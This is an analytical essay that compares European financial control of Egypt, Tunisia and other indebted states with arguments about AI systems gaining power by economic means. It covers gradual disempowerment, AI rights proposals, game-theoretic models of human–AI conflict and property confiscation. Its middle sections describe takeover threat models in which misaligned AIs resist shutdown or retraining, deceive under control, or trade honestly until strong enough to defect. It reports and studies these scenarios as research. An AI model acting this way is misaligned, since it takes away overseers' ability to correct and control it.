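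After supersanctions, the debtors' credit improved. In the seven countries with usable figures, the average spread fell by 8.5 points, from 13.5 to 5.0. Costa Rica alone accounts for more than a third of that fall. The study reports a similar fall of 8 points, but the averages printed in its table, 16.0 and 4.0, do not match the table's rows. Countries were in default for nearly 47 per cent of the period before the supersanction and almost none of the period afterwards. The published version of the study, *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010), kept the main conclusion that outside control improved fiscal discipline and reduced the risk of default.

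They also work out how likely investors thought a default was when they bought new bonds. Suppose a safe bond returns *S* per cent and a risky one *R* per cent, and that investors would lose everything in a default. If they care only about the average return, the chance of default *p* must satisfy:

*R*(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = *S*, so *p* = (*R* − *S*) / (*R* + 100)

With *R* at 8 and *S* at 3, the implied chance of default, *p*, is 5/108, or 4.6 per cent. If investors expected to lose only their interest, the same 8 per cent bond would imply a chance of 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, so the level of *p* depends heavily on how much one assumes investors would lose in a default. The average *p* across five countries fell from 4.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and Egypt's fell from 4.4 to 0.6. This fall is more informative than the levels, but it rests on 42 bond issues, only six of them Egyptian, and in Nicaragua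 *p* rose.

Despite its large sample, the study cannot show how much the commissions in Egypt and Tunisia helped creditors, as distinct from the armies that followed. It dates foreign control in Egypt from 1881, so it counts the first five years of the Caisse as a time without such control and combines the effects of the debt settlement with those of the British occupation. Tunisia, which had a commission for twelve years before it was invaded, is missing from the price comparisons.

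Supersanctions did not help everyone who did business with the debtor. Using about 9,700 yearly figures for trade between 322 pairs of countries, Mitchener and Weidenmier find no general fall in trade after a default. But under supersanctions they estimate falls of about 30 per cent for Venezuela, 20 per cent for Greece and 42 to 47 per cent for Egypt. An earlier version of the paper, *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* (2004), found a significant fall only where creditor countries used gunboat diplomacy. The results for financial control are therefore less secure than those for blockades, where the reason for a fall in trade is obvious.

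The political scientist Michael Tomz disputes the importance of force. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, a study of three centuries of foreign lending, he argues that governments repay mainly because investors judge them by their record. In his view, creditors' governments rarely attacked a country because it had defaulted, and well-known attacks, such as the one on Venezuela, had other causes, above all harm to foreigners and their property. Mitchener and Weidenmier reply in effect that reputation alone was too weak to make governments repay. They cite an estimate by the economists Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer that a defaulter paid only 0.9 percentage points more interest a year after settling with its creditors, and 0.45 points more after ten years.

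Their list of supersanctions is closer to Tomz's position than their language implies. Of its twelve entries, eight are cases of foreign financial administration, three are threats, and one, Venezuela, is an actual use of force, though Britain also had to invade Egypt to gain the control listed there. Even if one counts both, armed force followed fewer than one default in twenty. Weidenmier himself doubts how much lending the fear of force could support. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier 2004) studies the cotton bonds that the Confederacy sold in England during the American Civil War. They paid for less than 2 per cent of its spending, and he concludes that larger loans would have needed reputation or some other sanction behind them.

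Tomz is probably right that default by itself seldom brought an attack, but that leaves open whether financial control made a later conquest more likely. In Egypt, the invasion came six years after the default, with financial control in between. A study of military responses to default could easily miss that sequence.

### The selection problem

A simple count suggests that financial control was dangerous for the debtor. Of the 25 defaulters on Mitchener and Weidenmier's list, twelve faced supersanctions. Three of those twelve, Tunisia, Egypt and Morocco, came under European rule, but none of the other thirteen defaulters did. American troops also occupied two countries that had faced supersanctions, Nicaragua from 1912 and the Dominican Republic from 1916.

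But Mitchener and Weidenmier note that supersanctions typically fell on countries with strategic or military importance to a creditor power. That importance could lead a power to want the territory even without a debt.

An invented example shows how misleading the count could be. Suppose ten defaulters are strategically important and ten are not. The powers impose control on eight of the important countries and two of the others. They later conquer four of the eight important countries under control, one of the two important countries without it, and none of the unimportant ones. Four of the ten controlled countries then lose their independence, compared with one of the ten uncontrolled countries. Control appears to make conquest four times as likely, although it has no effect in this example. Even if control had protected some countries, it could still have looked harmful.

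One way around the problem would be to compare important countries under financial control with important ones that were not. This is impossible for Africa, where the danger of colonisation was greatest, because all four African defaulters on the list (Tunisia, Egypt, Morocco and Liberia) came under control. Only Liberia, whose customs American officials ran, remained independent. Over the same decades European powers took most of the rest of the continent, usually where they had no bondholders to protect, so an African state evidently did not need a foreign debt to lose its independence.

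Mitchener and Weidenmier address a related problem by looking at Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic, which kept defaulting after private creditors seized their assets but paid reliably after the United States stepped in. This is reasonable evidence that outside control made governments pay, but it does not help judge whether control led to conquest. The order of events in each country is a better guide to that than the totals.

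### What the colonised debtors had in common

The three colonised debtors were all in North Africa, close to something a great power already valued. Tunisia and Morocco bordered French Algeria, and Egypt had the canal. Greece and Serbia were European states whose independence the great powers had formally recognised. In Latin America the United States discouraged European conquest, and did so effectively after its civil war. Location is the difference that best matches which debtors were colonised, and it existed before any of the loans.

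In each colonised country one power could also act alone. France had an army next door to Tunisia and Morocco, and Britain had the strongest navy in the Mediterranean. No power could do so in Istanbul, where Russia, Austria, Britain and later Germany all had interests they would have defended.

The consent of rival powers mattered for similar reasons. France had British and German encouragement over Tunisia from 1878. Tunçer quotes The Economist, which wrote in April 1881 that it made no difference to Britain who ruled the southern shore of the Mediterranean as long as Egypt was left alone. France obtained British consent over Morocco in 1904 and German consent in 1911, both in return for concessions. Britain had no such agreement over Egypt. It could invade because its rivals were unwilling to fight, but France remained free to use the Caisse against the occupation until Britain offered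 it Morocco.

Revolt is the difference most closely connected with financial control. In Egypt and Morocco, foreign control of revenue had helped turn people against their rulers before Britain acted against Urabi's movement and France marched to Fez. Tunisia fits less well, because its tax revolt came before the commission and the resistance of 1881 came after the invasion.

Other states under foreign financial control had revolts. Serbian officers murdered their king in 1903. In August 1909 Greek officers camped at Goudi, outside Athens. They forced out the government and demanded army reforms, much as Urabi's officers had done in Cairo in 1881. Greece had been under an international financial commission for eleven years, but no foreign power invaded.

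## Arguments about AI takeover by economic means

Foreign creditors drew on Greece's taxes for decades without any foreign power taking over its government. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI systems that gained economic power would also gain political control.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over society and humans cannot take it back. A takeover by economic means would begin with AI systems earning money, owning assets and investing, or with governments and firms coming to depend on work that only AI can do. Such a takeover might involve force only at the end, or not at all.

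### Who would hold the economic power

Much of the disagreement arises because people imagine different holders of that power. One is a single misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It might earn money by trading or by working online under false names, then spend it on computers, allies or weapons. It would have a plan, so people could in principle discover the plan and stop it.

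Power could also pass to many AI systems with no common plan, even if none of them sought power. One system might set a retailer's prices while others approve loans or draft regulations. People would lose control because they could no longer understand the systems' combined effects or manage without them.

Power could instead stay with people and firms that use AI, such as the owners of a leading AI company or a president with an automated army. This is not strictly an AI takeover, because some humans remain in charge. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome of this kind, in which human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work, concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. People outside the small group in charge might find the result hard to tell from an AI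 takeover. The group might also later lose control to the AI systems it relied on.

A measure that works against one of these holders may do nothing against another. An off switch could stop a single misaligned AI, but it is little use if the people gaining power own the switch.

### When governments and firms stop needing people

The gradual account owes much to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubted the usual story of a powerful, malicious system that takes its makers by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two other ways to fail. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, so a society that relies on it may get higher sales and better survey results while the things those numbers stand for get worse. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In the second failure, "going out with a bang", training happens to favour patterns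 of behaviour that expand their own influence, much as competition favours firms that grow. These patterns could come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown.

People might keep using systems they did not understand. A forum discussion of Christiano's argument, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, compares giving them up to living like the Amish, only more extreme, which most people never consider. Warning signs would also be weak, because the same systems would be producing the reports that all was well.

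*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the slow failure into a theory about institutions. It argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. A firm needs workers, a government needs taxpayers, and a ruler who wants to clear a square needs soldiers who will obey. AI that replaces human labour and judgement can weaken both kinds of influence.

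The process could start with ordinary competition. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so even reluctant managers follow. Wages then become a smaller share of income, and companies have less reason to make what wage-earners want. The government draws more revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it loses less if workers are poor or angry. If AI also replaces police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that they might refuse orders. Each change makes the next one easier, because the companies that have gained most can spend on lobbying and the media.

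Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans have a shrinking share of a growing economy and may live very comfortably, but they have little say in where the economy is going. In the absolute case, they can no longer reliably get what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The absolute case is worse, but people might accept the relative one for years because their incomes were rising.

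*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the motives of those already in power. It starts from the "resource curse", in which states that live on oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax them. An earlier essay that became part of the series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, extends this to capital in general, including factories, data centres and money. In a summary of the series, also titled *The intelligence curse*, the process begins with freezes on entry-level hiring, followed by layoffs that move up through each company.

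To illustrate the change in motive, suppose £1 spent on schools raises the pupils' later earnings by £4. If the government takes a quarter of those earnings in tax, it gets its pound back. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling raises earnings by only 40p, the government gets back 10p. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the schools, though one that cared about children would still pay for them.

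The argument's weakness is that governments already support many people who bring in no revenue. Pensioners receive a great deal of public money in rich democracies, largely because they vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so the resource curse is better evidence about countries with weak institutions than about countries where voters are already powerful. Governments also collect taxes by law, so voters could decide to tax AI companies heavily and share out the proceeds. This objection is strong as long as elections decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections depend on officials and soldiers accepting the result, and that AI might replace these people too.

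In a newer criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) finds that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, assume that AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. This is questionable because millions of people losing their incomes might strike, riot or elect a government that promised to shut the data centres, and a financial crisis could cut off the money for building more. Still, an interruption would preserve human control only if people used it to change course. A two-year halt followed by the same competition would only delay the loss of control.

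The gradual view has support outside the group that first proposed it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a July blog post, sorts possible disasters into types, including a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. Its author guesses that if AGI turns out badly, this is how it will happen. The guess is reasonable, but the post also describes the category as a catch-all, which makes it more likely from the outset because it includes every disaster the other categories leave out.

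### Whether trade would keep the peace

Some writers think violence is the greater danger and that giving AI systems economic power could prevent it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They expect the first AGIs to be at least somewhat misaligned, and they ask how humans and AGIs with conflicting aims could avoid a fight. In an AXRP interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib said the underlying intuition is that how AIs treat humans will depend significantly on how humans treat them.

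Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its system misaligned will want to shut it down or retrain it. The system will want to prevent this, because either would stop it from pursuing its current aims. Salib and Goldstein assign invented payoffs to the two sides.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
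| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying passive. If the AI does not attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying passive. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

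A promise not to delete or mistreat AIs would not reliably prevent conflict, because everything the promise gives AIs comes from humans. Suppose humans keep exploiting an AI that does not resist, and give it something in return. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it would do better by fighting back. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do no better than by leaving the AI alone. If humans have 5,000 to divide, they can give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500. If they have only 3,999, no division meets both conditions. The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, since humans could gain by breaking it later.

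Trade differs because it creates something to share. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would be better off. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the winner of a war would face no court. But a court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then for another. In the model each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so the total passes the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack after:

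5,000 / 3 = 1,667 exchanges

Attacking first would then mean giving up something more valuable. However, this leaves out discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains, and the chance that trade will break down. Salib and Goldstein write that including discounting would in general just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth:

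3 / (1 − *d*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With a thousand exchanges a year, that condition holds even if the value of trade falls by up to 45 per cent annually. With a hundred a year, the limit is about 6 per cent, so an AI that saw a one-in-ten chance each year of humans cancelling its rights would do better to attack. Peace therefore depends on the volume of trade being large compared with what either side could seize.

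Even when trade is worth more, two outcomes are stable. Both sides trade if each expects the other to trade, and both attack if each expects an attack. If an AI thinks humans are equally likely to trade or attack, attacking brings it an average of 3,000 and trading brings half the total value of trade, so it should trade only if that total is above 6,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem, and they favor putting rights into law partly because this would signal to AIs that humans meant to cooperate.

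They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This makes the idea plausible, but the people in all these groups could hurt one another. Egypt was also selling most of its exports to Britain when Britain invaded.

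The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines, even if it could do the work better itself, because human labor doesn't use chips.

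They concede that this fails if energy is the scarce resource, since humans need energy to live. An AI might then prefer to take over the power supply and let people starve. A commenter on the forum page *AI rights for human safety* objects that copying an AI takes almost nothing beyond the computing power to run it, so specialised copies could do every job more efficiently than any human. The commenter adds that a lasting shortage of computing power is a poor basis for long-term hopes. The objection is not decisive, because the copies would still compete for chips. But comparative advantage shows only that some trade will be worthwhile, not that people can live on what they earn from it.

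Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion less formally. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) criticises AI control, a research programme that tries to stop misaligned systems from escaping human supervision. He thinks control gives these systems a reason to deceive, and that legal freedom would let them pursue their aims openly. He adds that little would go wrong if aligning AI turns out to be easy. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes legal autonomy from the kind of protection adults give children. Openness would help humans see what AI systems wanted, but an AI might use its freedom to trade honestly only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

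Salib and Goldstein take that danger seriously. They expect rights to matter mainly for systems of moderate power, which humans cannot fully control but which would still suffer in a war. Rights would make matters worse if such a system used its earnings to grow so powerful that it could defeat humans with almost no losses and had nothing left to gain from trade. They would therefore refuse AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Further rules could bar AIs from investing in weapons or political influence and require them to report how they use their computing power.

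Success on these terms might still leave humans with little control. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should accept any peaceful division that gives them more. But if the AI side's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, fighting gives it:

0.9 × 80 = 72 per cent

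Humans can expect 8 per cent from the same war, so a peaceful division could leave them with anything between 8 and 28 per cent. AI systems would own most of the world under any such agreement. A reader who fears war might welcome it, but Kulveit and colleagues would recognise it as relative disempowerment.

### How quickly a small share could grow

A simple sum shows how AI systems might come to own so much. Suppose they control 0.1 per cent of all wealth, and their assets grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 5 per cent. They hold half when their assets, which began at 1/999 of the rest, have caught up:

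(1.30 / 1.05)^*t* = 999, so *t* = ln 999 / ln(1.30 / 1.05) = 32 years

If their assets doubled every year, growth of 100 per cent, the same calculation gives about 11 years.

| Year | Share at 30 per cent growth | Share at 100 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 20 | 6.7% | over 99% |
| 30 | 38% | over 99% |

At the slower rate, AI systems' share of wealth stays below 7 per cent for twenty years and then rises to more than a third in the next ten. Someone who judged the danger by the size of the share would see little reason to act for most of that time. Everyone else would also be getting richer, and their wealth would have grown nearly fivefold by the time AI systems held half of the total.

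The growth rates are assumptions, and they become harder to believe as the investor's share of total wealth rises. A small investor can earn 30 per cent a year by finding opportunities that others have missed, but an investor who holds half of all wealth could earn that much only if the whole economy were growing extraordinarily fast. In the slower example, total wealth would be growing by 17.5 per cent a year when the investor's share reached half.

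The calculation also requires a reason why humans would not earn the same returns. If people own shares in the companies that build and run AI, their wealth grows with those companies. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on forecasts of a fully automated economy, questions the presumption that humans would keep most of the capital, and points out that such forecasts tend to assume AIs never acquire much property of their own. Humans might fall behind if AI systems invested better or spent less, but neither is certain to produce a gap of 25 percentage points every year for three decades.

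"Control" is ambiguous too. An AI that manages a pension fund chooses the investments, but the fund belongs to its members, who can dismiss the manager. An AI with its own property could keep what it earned. The table would show the same figures in both cases, even though the AIs would have very different amounts of power.

Taxes could change the result completely. To keep the share at 0.1 per cent, a government would have to take each year a fraction *x* of the AI systems' assets such that:

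1.30 × (1 − *x*) = 1.05, so *x* = 19 per cent

If assets doubled every year, the tax would need to take 47.5 per cent. These are very heavy taxes on wealth, but no law of economics rules them out. The largest omission from the calculation, then, is who enforces ownership. Owners' assets are secure only if courts, police and soldiers protect them.

### What a government could take back

If humans control those institutions, they can confiscate what an AI owns, so economic power alone cannot complete a takeover. This view seems to have no standard text. Salib and Goldstein state it most clearly, and use it to argue for AI rights. They point out that an AI's owner can currently take whatever the AI earns from a bargain, forbid it to make other bargains, and delete it if it disobeys. Even a right to make contracts would be nearly useless without property rights, because governments or private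 individuals could seize the proceeds.

An AI's money is a record in somebody's bank, and its computers are in buildings that need electricity and that police can reach. It might hide some of its assets or move them abroad, but it could not defend them. To keep its wealth from a government determined to take it, the AI would need force of its own or allies with force, and it would then no longer be relying on economic means.

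Wealthy groups have often been this vulnerable. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Their wealth did not protect them and even made them a target. But the Inquisition also hurt Portugal's trade. Emmer describes how foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, because a partner who went to prison could not repay his debts.

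Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) builds a general argument on costs of this kind. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in AI development going ahead (AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026). He asks why the other forty-nine states do not seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that people would stop working and investing because nobody would feel their property was safe. He cites the economic collapse in Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops, although a civil war was also under way.

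Assadi mainly explains why AI systems with property would not rob humans: each AI would fear being next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his does not depend on human labour staying valuable, since robbing people who live entirely on their investments would still make every other owner nervous. He also thinks AI rights would encourage better alignment. If AIs could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building systems that wanted to pay it back.

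The same reasoning suggests that governments would lose a lot by robbing AIs, especially once AIs did much of the work, because the AIs might stop working. This gives governments a reason for restraint, but it doesn't prevent them from seizing AIs' property. Assadi's argument is also much stronger against seizing everyone's property than against seizing the property of one clearly marked group. His own examples include the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States and had adopted European farming methods. Andrew Jackson's administration removed them to Oklahoma anyway. Assadi argues that this made other tribes distrust American promises and worsened costly wars. Yet white Americans went on trusting their own property rights, so a government evidently can rob outsiders without frightening everybody else. A human government might treat AIs as outsiders in this way, and AIs might do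 the same to humans.

Assadi acknowledges that owners could draw such a line, and he discusses three cases in which his argument would fail:

- A single AI might surpass everyone so quickly that it had no partners to frighten.
- AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights to settle disputes.
- AIs might simply agree that only AIs could own things.

He considers the first unlikely. It would probably require AI systems to improve their own software faster and faster, which depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that recent AI research meets that condition. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data, which a very fast process would lack. He puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent, though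 he calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

Assadi argues that AIs would still struggle to coordinate because they would have secrets from one another and difficulty binding themselves to promises. As a warning, he cites Tasmania, where British settlers met a small population that had been isolated for thousands of years and had no authorities to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of the Tasmanians and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that humans are safer if many different AIs join the existing economy gradually than if a separate society of powerful AIs appears suddenly. This is sensible advice about violence, but Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose control through this kind of gradual entry into the economy.

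Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments can seize property, but they do not expect this to protect humans permanently. Confiscation depends on people who carry out the order, and AI could take over their jobs too. If AI systems run the banks' records, guard the data centres and operate the army's drones, the government would have to ask AI systems to act against other AI systems. They might obey, as police officers arrest other police officers, but the government would be relying on their alignment rather than its own strength.

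Governments might also become unwilling to confiscate while they still can. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research questions, describes political power as the natural end point of concentration, because economic, military and ideological power all tend to convert into it. A company with a large share of national income can pay for campaigns, and ministers will hesitate to close it if the budget depends on its taxes. Carvalho retells a fable in which an AI gains executive power through a plan to clear the national debt. The fable isn't evidence, but voters facing a large debt might well hand over power in return for a plan that looks competent, even if nobody could have seized that power.

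The possibility of confiscation is more reassuring about a single misaligned AI with hidden savings and no allies than about many AI systems with no common plan. A government could legally seize all of those systems, but it would then have to run hospitals, ports and payment systems without them. People and firms that use AI already have full property rights and lawyers to defend those rights, so taking their wealth would require a political fight that they might win.

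The timing of confiscation also matters. In the example where their assets double every year, AI systems hold 2.4 per cent of wealth after five years and 39 per cent after ten. Confiscating those assets in the fifth year would cause fairly little disruption, but few politicians would think it urgent. By the tenth year they would see the urgency, but confiscation would then disrupt more than a third of the economy.

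Salib and Goldstein would rather preserve humans' ability to retaliate than rely on a government to act in time. They argue that an off switch would not have to work every time, since even a fair chance of it working would make an attack less attractive. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips, which people could manage without much more easily than AI systems could.

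## How far the comparison with AI systems holds

No writer on AI risk seems to have used Egypt, Tunisia or their debt commissions as a precedent for AI systems gaining power, so the comparison tested here has no published defenders or critics. Writers on AI have used other conquests as precedents, though, and some of those comparisons are close to this one.

### Precedents that writers on AI have used

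The nearest comparison is a blog post by Eltaher in *The Wasp Doctrine*, a series that likens conquerors to a wasp that paralyses its prey and keeps it alive. He sees the modern successors to the Caisse as infrastructure loans that give the lender strategic control if the borrower defaults. He compares Cromer's place in every Egyptian ministry to that of the cloud and social media platforms on which governments now rely. He writes about companies and states, and hardly mentions AI systems. His comparison between the threat of cutting off a vital supply and the British guns at Alexandria is less convincing. A company that cuts off a government loses a customer, whereas Britain went on to govern Egypt and control its taxes.

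Allison Stanger prefers a comparison with the East India Company. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), she compares the Company's gradual takeover of India with the rise of AI companies and of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. An essay on the blog (Roughly) Daily begins with the Company's charter of 1600, which let it trade and defend its commercial interests. By 1765 the Company controlled tax collection in provinces with about 20 million people. Eltaher notes that the local ruler stayed on his throne and remained responsible for the expensive work of administration.

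This resembles a protectorate, but it is a poor example of economic control coming before force. The Mughal emperor who granted the tax rights had just lost a war, and the Company collected the taxes with its own army. Egypt and Tunisia are a better test because their creditors gained control of revenues years before any invasion.

Another lender acquired territory without conquering the debtor. *AI's debt colony*, a 2026 blog post, recounts that Emperor Charles V could not repay the Welser banking family, so in 1528 he gave it the province of Venezuela to exploit. The Welsers sold the settlers food, horses and arms on credit, and within months everyone owed them money. The colony lasted eighteen years. But the land Charles used to pay his debt belonged to other people, and he kept his throne.

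*Precedents for the Unprecedented* comes closer to AI takeover, because it gives an AI system itself a role in the historical comparison. The essay, which its author wrote with extensive help from AI, matches thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with cases from history. In one of these cases, the late Ottoman Empire, the AI corresponds to the debtor. The European powers kept refinancing the sultan because they feared his collapse more than his weakness, and governments might keep a dangerous AI running for the same reason. If AI can be compared to the debtor in the Ottoman case as easily as to the creditor, a loose resemblance proves very little, and the comparison has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

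### Two versions of the comparison

In one version of the comparison, the AI is a lender that gains rights over a government's revenue when the government cannot pay. In the other, it is the controller-general, like Evelyn Baring in 1880, and a government trusts it to run accounts that officials no longer understand.

| Egypt and Tunisia | AI as lender | AI as controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers needed foreign money | A government needs an AI's capital | A government needs an AI's work |
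| Lenders took named taxes as security | Taxes go straight to the AI | The AI decides who gets paid first |
| Foreigners could sue the government | The AI can own claims and sue | An AI-run company can sue |
| Rulers missed payments | The government misses a payment to the AI | Officials cannot check the accounts |
| Europeans entered the finance ministry | The AI demands supervision | The AI already does the work |
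| Officers and landowners rebelled | People resist the AI's claims | People resist its decisions |
| An army answered the revolt | The AI has force, or a state acts for it | The army depends on AI, or a state acts for it |

### A government's needs and its revenue

No AI system is known to have capital that a government wants to borrow. Most governments can sell bonds to many investors, so an AI with money would have little special to offer. Governments have fewer sources for the work that AI does. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes their growing dependence on a small number of firms and jurisdictions for AI.

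*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, an organisation would need more AI to keep up, and eventually removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk their collapse. Ismail came to depend on short-term bills in a similar way. The prediction about AI still needs testing. A tax office could work without its AI systems for one week each year and record the delays and costs. Changing supplier would be a weaker test of dependence, because Ismail could choose among banks and still depended on foreign lending.

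The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* takes the opposite view, that countries that use AI widely and negotiate clearly will renew their sovereignty. This is plausible for some countries, just as a well-run government can borrow to build a railway and become richer. However, the institute says success depends on political focus and capable institutions, which Ismail's government lacked. The states most likely to become dependent are probably the least able to follow the institute's advice.

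Pledged revenues have no obvious counterpart in AI. In the nearest proposal, money would move the other way, from AI companies to the state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the warning of Kulveit and colleagues that governments may neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need. It proposes introducing a token tax, a charge on the small units of text that AI models process, before that happens. Its main parallel is with oil states, but it wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

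There is also a tension in the proposal, because a token tax would itself make the state depend on AI for revenue. Suppose AI companies supply 60 per cent of a government's income and threaten to move a third of their business abroad. The government would stand to lose:

0.60 × 1/3 = 20 per cent of its revenue

Ministers might make large concessions to avoid that. But the government would still receive the money first and decide how to spend it, whereas Egypt's pledged taxes went straight to the Caisse. A closer parallel would be a law that sent public money to an account under an AI's control without a yearly vote.

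### Courts, companies and wallets

From 1875, foreigners could sue the Egyptian government in the mixed courts. AI systems have no such right in the United States, where they are not legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny them legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

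A more specific Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning property or financial accounts, and would void any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. The rule on appointments matters because a company is a legal person that can hold a bank account and sue. AI Frontiers points out that the exclusion laws do not address whether a non-person can run a company, so AI agents might gain through a company much of what the law denies them directly.

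Missouri's bill would bar an AI from serving as a director, but a human director could still approve whatever an AI recommended. Riaz Pasha did something similar as Egypt's prime minister when he signed Baring's documents without reading them.

AI Frontiers opposes broad bans on legal status for AI because that status might be useful later. For instance, a judge could punish a lawbreaking AI by cutting off its computing power. AI Frontiers concedes that an AI could also use property rights to gather wealth and political power. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a forum post, mentions both possibilities and takes no firm position. The history of the mixed courts gives some support to both. The courts strengthened creditors against Egypt, but they also let creditors press claims without warships, and after 1882 they twice ruled against measures that Britain wanted.

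AI agents can already spend money, though in tiny amounts. The most widely used system built for the purpose is x402, which lets software pay for data or a service as part of an ordinary web request. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens that usually keep the value of a dollar. TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?* counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, an average of:

52.7 / 198.9 = $0.26

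The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it spends $52.7 million in about four minutes. Many of the payments may not come from AI agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the number of payments cannot measure adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high figure can manufacture one.

At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, AI agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services without a human approving each purchase. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) reports that each agent had its own wallet, preloaded with credit. More than 200 people took part, and payments that day totalled just over $1,000. The event showed that agents can pay, but it provides almost no evidence of whether they could build up capital.

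Other companies avoid giving agents money of their own. The Paypers' *Oobit launches AI Payments for stablecoins* describes a service in which the user approves each purchase and the AI assistant receives a single-use card, without ever having access to the user's balance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) says the first mistake is to assume that agents that spend on a company's behalf will need their own money. If AI systems normally receive only permission to spend, they will have nothing to lend. The version of the comparison in which an AI is the lender would become more credible if an AI had an account that no person could empty or close.

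### What a default would look like

Governments do not currently owe money to AI systems, so they cannot default on such debts. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a possible counterpart to the controller version of the comparison. In its mathematical model, people who let AI reason for them build up a stock of unverified reasoning. Their own ability to reason and check acts as collateral, like the asset behind a loan. While nothing goes wrong, people think the risk is low, so they rely on AI more and their skills decline. They also repair AI failures with more AI, much as Egypt paid interest out of new loans, and this makes later crises worse.

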